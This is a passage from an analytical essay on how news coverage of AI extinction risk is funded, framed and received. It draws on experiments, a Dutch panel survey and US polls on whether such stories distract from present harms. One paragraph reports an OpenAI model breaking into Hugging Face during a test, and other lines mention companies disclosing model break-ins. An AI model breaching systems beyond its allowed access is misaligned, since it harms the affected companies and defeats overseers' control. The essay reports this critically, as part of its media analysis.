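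Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on coverage of the technology industry, thinks these movements manufactured a panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she credits three donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for their work. As an example of what coverage leaves out, she notes that the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

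Those are good questions, but Weiss-Blatt mostly asks them about one side. She contrasts optimists who "build" with doomsayers who want to stop them "by any means necessary", although the builders also have donors and ideas, and far more money. Some of her own evidence also suggests a simpler cause of alarming headlines, which is that they attract readers. A *Guardian* writer told his followers that a piece on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Numbers like that give editors a reason to run alarming stories without a billionaire's encouragement.

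Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the same circles from 2009 to 2019, thinks the builders' ideology is itself the danger. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that the shared goal is to create superintelligence, replace or re-engineer humanity, and fill the universe with digital beings, and that the leading AI companies began as attempts to achieve this, with profit becoming important only after ChatGPT. According to Torres, the warnings of extinction cover only what happens if the plan goes wrong, but success would probably also end the human species, because posthumans would replace it.

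When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he defined it by what happens to Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential, which is not quite the same as what happens to people. Someone could use the term, sincerely want to reduce the risk, and still be content for machines to succeed us. Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" does not have this ambiguity. A reporter can find out what a source means by asking, "If humans died out and AI carried on, would you count that as a catastrophe?"

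Torres's history is too sweeping. Google and Meta are in the AI race, and neither began as a project to build posthumans, though Google later bought DeepMind, whose founders had links to these circles. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. This is evidence of influence, although Habryka has a reason to boast of it, but leaders can be influenced by a forum without sharing a plan to replace humanity.

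The two critics therefore agree on many of the facts but draw opposite conclusions. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to be more suspicious of the warnings so that developers can keep building AI, while Torres wants them to treat the developers and many of the people warning about them as one movement. Neither account explains the concerns of Hinton and Bengio, who came from mainstream computer science and began to worry late. Nor does either account bear on whether engineers can control a superintelligent system, since a rationalist could be right about that for bad reasons.

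The journalists who know these movements best often have ties to the funders. Two of the three whom Torres names as understanding the movements are Kelsey Piper, who became known at Future Perfect, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. Weiss-Blatt quotes Piper too. An editor who ruled out every reporter with such ties would lose some of the people best able to provide the background that both critics want.

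### What a fair disclosure would contain

A disclosure should name the original source of the money, how much there was if that is known, and what the funder stands to gain from the story. Tofel advises newsrooms against naming only the intermediary through which an AI company's money passed. The same goes for Tarbell, since "with support from the Tarbell Center" means nothing to most readers. The note should also say who controlled the story, and it belongs in the article, not on a policy page. For NBC's report on the subpoenas it might have read:

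> *The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit, paid this reporter. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which appears in this story. Most of its money comes from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. NBC News editors supervised the reporting.*

Sources need a shorter disclosure, covering their employer, any shares they hold or gave up, and any movement they acknowledge belonging to, if it is relevant to what they are saying. Reporters should ask about membership instead of inferring it from a source's friends. They should disclose the same things about people who doubt the risk. Yann LeCun, for example, left Meta to start a company that is building an alternative to the language models he criticises. That doesn't make him wrong, any more than Hubinger's shares would make Hubinger wrong, but readers should know about it.

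Disclosing a conflict of interest can make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Reporters are not paid according to the size of an estimate, so the result may not apply to them. But it is a reason to have an editor with no connection to the funder check a story, in addition to disclosing the funding.

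## Does the coverage change opinion or crowd out present harms?

News about AI catastrophe probably makes people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and the best experiments so far found little sign that it makes them less worried about harms AI causes now. Polls can't show how much the September 2026 stories changed American opinion, because concern was already rising and other things also changed that summer. Extinction stories might also take up newspaper space or legislative time that present harms would otherwise get, but there is much less evidence about that.

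### Two kinds of distraction

On September 14, 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, two columnists argued that extinction talk is a distraction. Lennard (2026) called it "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in an Intercept column, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She did not claim to know what the chief executives believed, but she found their timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

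The science writer Philip Ball (2026) was more generous about motives, accepting in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. He wants urgent laws on AI, but to deal with fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks claims about extinction may create a "smokescreen" for these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

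The idea is older than the September coverage. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line to argue against it.

The distraction hypothesis can be a claim about readers, who might worry less about deepfakes after reading about extinction, or about institutions, which have limited front-page space and time for hearings. Lennard's complaint that the apocalypse story encourages people to ignore data centres is mostly about readers, while Truthdig's complaint that it misdirects regulation is about institutions. One claim could be true without the other, since readers might care about biased hiring software as much as ever even after their newspaper stopped covering it.

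Ball also has a separate complaint about how reporters assign blame. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, many reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In Entman's terms, "gone rogue" changes the cause of the problem from a company's poor security to the character of a machine. That is a good criticism of the wording, but it doesn't involve one harm displacing another, because both accounts describe the same break-in. The case is also hard to fit into the distraction hypothesis, which depends on separating present harms from future catastrophe, because the intrusion harmed a real company and people who fear a loss of control cite it as evidence.

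### Three experiments with headlines

The claim about readers is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The two political scientists preregistered their hypotheses, recording their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

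Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the topic would vary between groups but the liveliness of the writing would not.

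Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

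The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, after allowing for the 69 hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
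|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
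| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harm were also positive, whereas they should have been negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of the six is statistically significant.

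The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, though the paper's title doesn't reflect it. The third experiment had more participants and did not reproduce the fall. A calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the third experiment's result. However, the two experiments weren't identical. In the second, half the participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each type. The fall might also be a contrast effect, since someone who has just read about human extinction could rate the impact of job losses a little lower by comparison without caring any less about losing their own job.

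People thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. That is strange if they took the question literally, and it is a reason not to read too much into any single scale.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result and argued further that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of immediate harm, which fits that claim. The third experiment found an effect in the same direction, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The study therefore provides better evidence that extinction headlines don't distract from immediate harms than that they increase concern about them.

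None of this tests the claim about institutions. Participants could give every danger a ten, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank dangers in the first two experiments, which forces a choice, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also treats the study's result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the agendas of institutions.

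Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for following a month of news. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day, or whether repetition would strengthen it or make people tune out. Most participants had presumably seen both kinds of story before 2024, so the headlines may have told them little new. A television interview with a frightened researcher could have a larger effect, and a headline that somebody scrolls past could have none. Hoes put the finding more carefully than her paper's title does, saying in the AlphaGalileo press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

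### Ten months of news about ChatGPT

Surveying the same people repeatedly over months better reflects how they ordinarily read the news. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) report such a survey, conducted in the Netherlands in 2023. They looked for a moral panic, a short period of intense and mostly hostile public debate that exaggerates a threat. Scholars have blamed the news for such panics since the 1970s but have seldom compared news coverage with what its audience came to think.

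The team collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch outlets published between January and October. Software rated each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers also surveyed Dutch adults four times over the same months. The first survey included 1,212 people, and the last included 750 after dropouts and quality checks. To estimate how much coverage each person had seen, the researchers multiplied the number of days a week the person used each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had run in the previous four weeks. For some tests, they also weighted the articles by tone.

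The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT grew from 56% at the start of the year to 88% by the autumn. That rise fits the theory of moral panics, but hardly anything else did. The number of articles rose at first and then fell, the overall tone held steady, and the share of negative sentences declined.

Opinion of ChatGPT did not worsen either. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average was 3.58 in the winter, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.59 in the autumn. The average could have dipped in the spring without anyone changing their mind, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered this question, and many of them had only just heard of it. The dip is therefore weak evidence that the open letter calling for a pause, published on March 22, changed opinion.

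Exposure to the news predicted who learned about ChatGPT. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of those with fairly high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. Exposure to negative coverage did not predict a lower opinion of ChatGPT's effect on society, and exposure to positive coverage did not reliably predict a higher one. This is close to Bernard Cohen's remark that the press is better at directing people's attention to a subject than at telling them what to think about it.

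Some of that pattern could come from the measurements. Whether someone has heard of ChatGPT is easy to record, but "days a week with this newspaper" is a rough guide to which articles they read, and rough measures hide small effects. Dubèl and colleagues also point out that they couldn't test whether the news drives a panic because no panic took place. They studied only ChatGPT, and an article could praise it in every sentence that named it and still warn that its successors might kill everyone.

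### Did American opinion change in September 2026?

Pollsters had asked Americans about AI and extinction for more than three years by the time Coxon resigned, but in so many different ways that most of the results can't be compared. In October 2025, 53% of adults told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Around the start of June 2026, only 27% of registered voters said in a poll for the online magazine The Argument that extinction because of AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Differences in wording and in who answered are a likelier explanation for the gap than half the people who expected extinction changing their minds in eight months.

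A careless reporter could have compared the 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published on September 16, with June's 27% and announced that fear had more than doubled. Two days later, Landymore (2026) reported on a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The "now" in that headline implies a change, which a single poll cannot show, and believing that AI could destroy humanity isn't the same as being terrified.

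Two questions do allow a comparison over time:

| Question | Earlier polls | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |

YouGov put its extinction question to 20,810 adults in its first poll. Later samples were much smaller, with 1,989 people for YouGov (2023) in November and 1,112 for YouGov (2025) in June. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early 2026, reported that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't specify AI, so the figure doesn't belong in the same series.

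Poll results can change by chance because each poll reaches a different random group of people. The standard error measures how far a result typically falls from the true value because of this. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people and a share near 50%. The difference between two such polls includes the error from both, so its standard error is the square root of 1.6² + 1.6², or about 2.2 points. Statisticians usually multiply this by 1.96, which gives 4.4 points, a difference that chance alone would exceed only one time in twenty. A rise from 48% to 52% between two polls of 1,000 people could therefore happen without any change in opinion.

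The gap between real polls has to be larger than that, because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, which adds uncertainty. YouGov put the margin of error for its June 2025 poll at about 4 points, compared with 2.9 from the simple formula. Two polls with that margin would have to differ by about 5.7 points, so the rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is barely large enough. It also happened more than a year before Coxon resigned.

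On the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about daily life, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, described the latest result as "little changed". The large increase therefore came before the month of extinction stories, and the 2-point fall afterwards is well within sampling error. A question about daily life could easily miss a new fear of extinction, though. In the September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but there is no matching figure from March.

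Opinion has changed most clearly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Even if each poll included only about 300 liberals, chance could explain a change of 8 points but would be very unlikely to explain a rise of 19. However, the rise occurred over three years, and the two polls can't show how much of it came in the last few weeks.

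The split is also hard to explain if the news simply made people afraid. In the 27-country count of articles from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones did, yet conservatives' concern did not change. Liberals may have come to distrust AI because they associated its owners with a president they disliked, or conservatives may have discounted the warnings because of the same association. Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax the week before, but the partisan gap predated his remark.

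### Support for regulation

Most Americans already wanted more regulation before September. In a poll that ended on April 2, 2026, 48% told YouGov (2026) that AI should be much more regulated, and another 27% said somewhat more. At about the same time, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These figures don't show that support rose from 75% to 86%, because "more regulation" and "independent safety standards" are different proposals, and people often prefer a specific safeguard to regulation in general.

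Extinction coverage did not persuade most people to support a permanent ban. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. People also still worried about more familiar dangers. After three weeks of stories about AI escaping control, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

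Voters can also worry about extinction without treating AI as a political priority. In The Argument's June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two. If coverage were setting the political agenda, the 6% figure would rise. Asking voters for their top two issues again in October would have been a better test of the September coverage than another poll about fear.

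Another problem with YouGov's main question, raised in a comment on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, is that "how concerned" doesn't make clear whether people should take the probability of extinction into account. Somebody who thinks extinction would be dreadful but almost impossible could reasonably answer "very" or "not at all".

### Why a larger change would not settle it

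Suppose one pollster had asked the same question on September 1 and October 1 and found a rise of 10 points. That would be too large for sampling error, but it would not show that news coverage caused the rise. The companies had disclosed break-ins by their models over the summer, and OpenAI disclosed more cases in mid-September. New models came out, candidates advertised against data centres, and some people lost work to AI. People would have learned about many of these events from the news, but learning about an event is different from being persuaded by a frame or a run of headlines.

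If a survey was already under way when Coxon posted, researchers could better isolate the coverage's effect by comparing people who answered on September 7 with people who answered on September 10. Few other causes would have had time to change opinion in three days, although late respondents may differ from early ones. Surveying the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted. Researchers could also compare heavy and light users of the outlets that covered the resignation most. The Dutch study shows that this is possible, but that the measures are still crude.

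### Space in the news and time in government

Research on other subjects makes the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis plausible. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send aid to equally needy victims when another event, such as the Olympic Games, left less room for the disaster in the news. A week of stories about extinction could similarly displace a story about facial recognition.

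A story about extinction competes with everything else an editor could run, though critics tend to assume it competes only with stories about AI's other harms. It might equally push out a story about a new phone. It could even add to coverage of those other harms, if a reporter newly assigned to AI goes on to write about deepfakes. In the years researchers have counted, extinction came up in only about 7% of articles about AI's negative impacts, too few to displace much. September 2026 may have been different, which someone could check by counting stories about bias, surveillance and deepfakes in the same outlets before and after September 8.

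The best-documented case in government is 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement had just made catastrophe risk prominent. The evidence from that year is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 30 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and privacy that year. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit two days after the order, three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers argued that other international bodies already dealt with those subjects. Critics could reply that crowding out can seem like a reasonable division of work to the people doing it.

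Funding did not obviously move away from work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than double its largest previous grant to the group. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so this one may reflect priorities from before the warnings about AI catastrophe.

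Lennard's example offers a partial test. If extinction talk distracted people from data centres, opposition to them should have weakened that autumn. Instead, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures seven weeks after her column. Opposition might have been stronger without Coxon, but it could have won only one more of those measures.

### Did any of it reach lawmakers?

Politicians talked about extinction more after the September coverage, but the coverage may not have been the cause. On September 16, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen as wanting to "pump the brakes" on AI until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. He spoke just after a week of alarming news, but the timing is weak evidence that the news influenced him. He might have been reacting to a briefing, the summer's break-ins or his constituents, or he might already have held that view.

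Bernie Sanders linked his argument more clearly to expert warnings, though not to any particular news story. According to Ball, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that people would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were giving such warnings, and he named Geoffrey Hinton. He had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, so his remarks don't show that the September coverage changed his position, though it may have given him an audience and a better argument.

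Some politicians' statements about AI risk can be traced to a specific text, but that text is often not journalism. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. When Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point in November 2026, he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's description, from an old blog post, of superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, so in that exchange, at least, a present-day worry displaced extinction.

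Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay is an unusually direct case of a published article reaching a government. The day after it appeared, a Fox News reporter at a White House briefing quoted its prediction that everyone would die and asked the press secretary for a response. People laughed, and the press secretary talked about the administration's existing work on AI. The essay had no visible effect on policy.

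Lawmakers have raised the distraction hypothesis too. Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe, and it listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as the nearer dangers. Its wording closely resembles the columnists' argument, but the idea could have come from witnesses or from the members themselves.

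To show that a news story influenced a law, a researcher would need something like drafts of the bill from before and after the story, and a staff member who could explain the difference. Journalists could gather some of this evidence. When a senator calls for safeguards the week after a frightening headline, a reporter can ask what the senator thought a month earlier and what changed.
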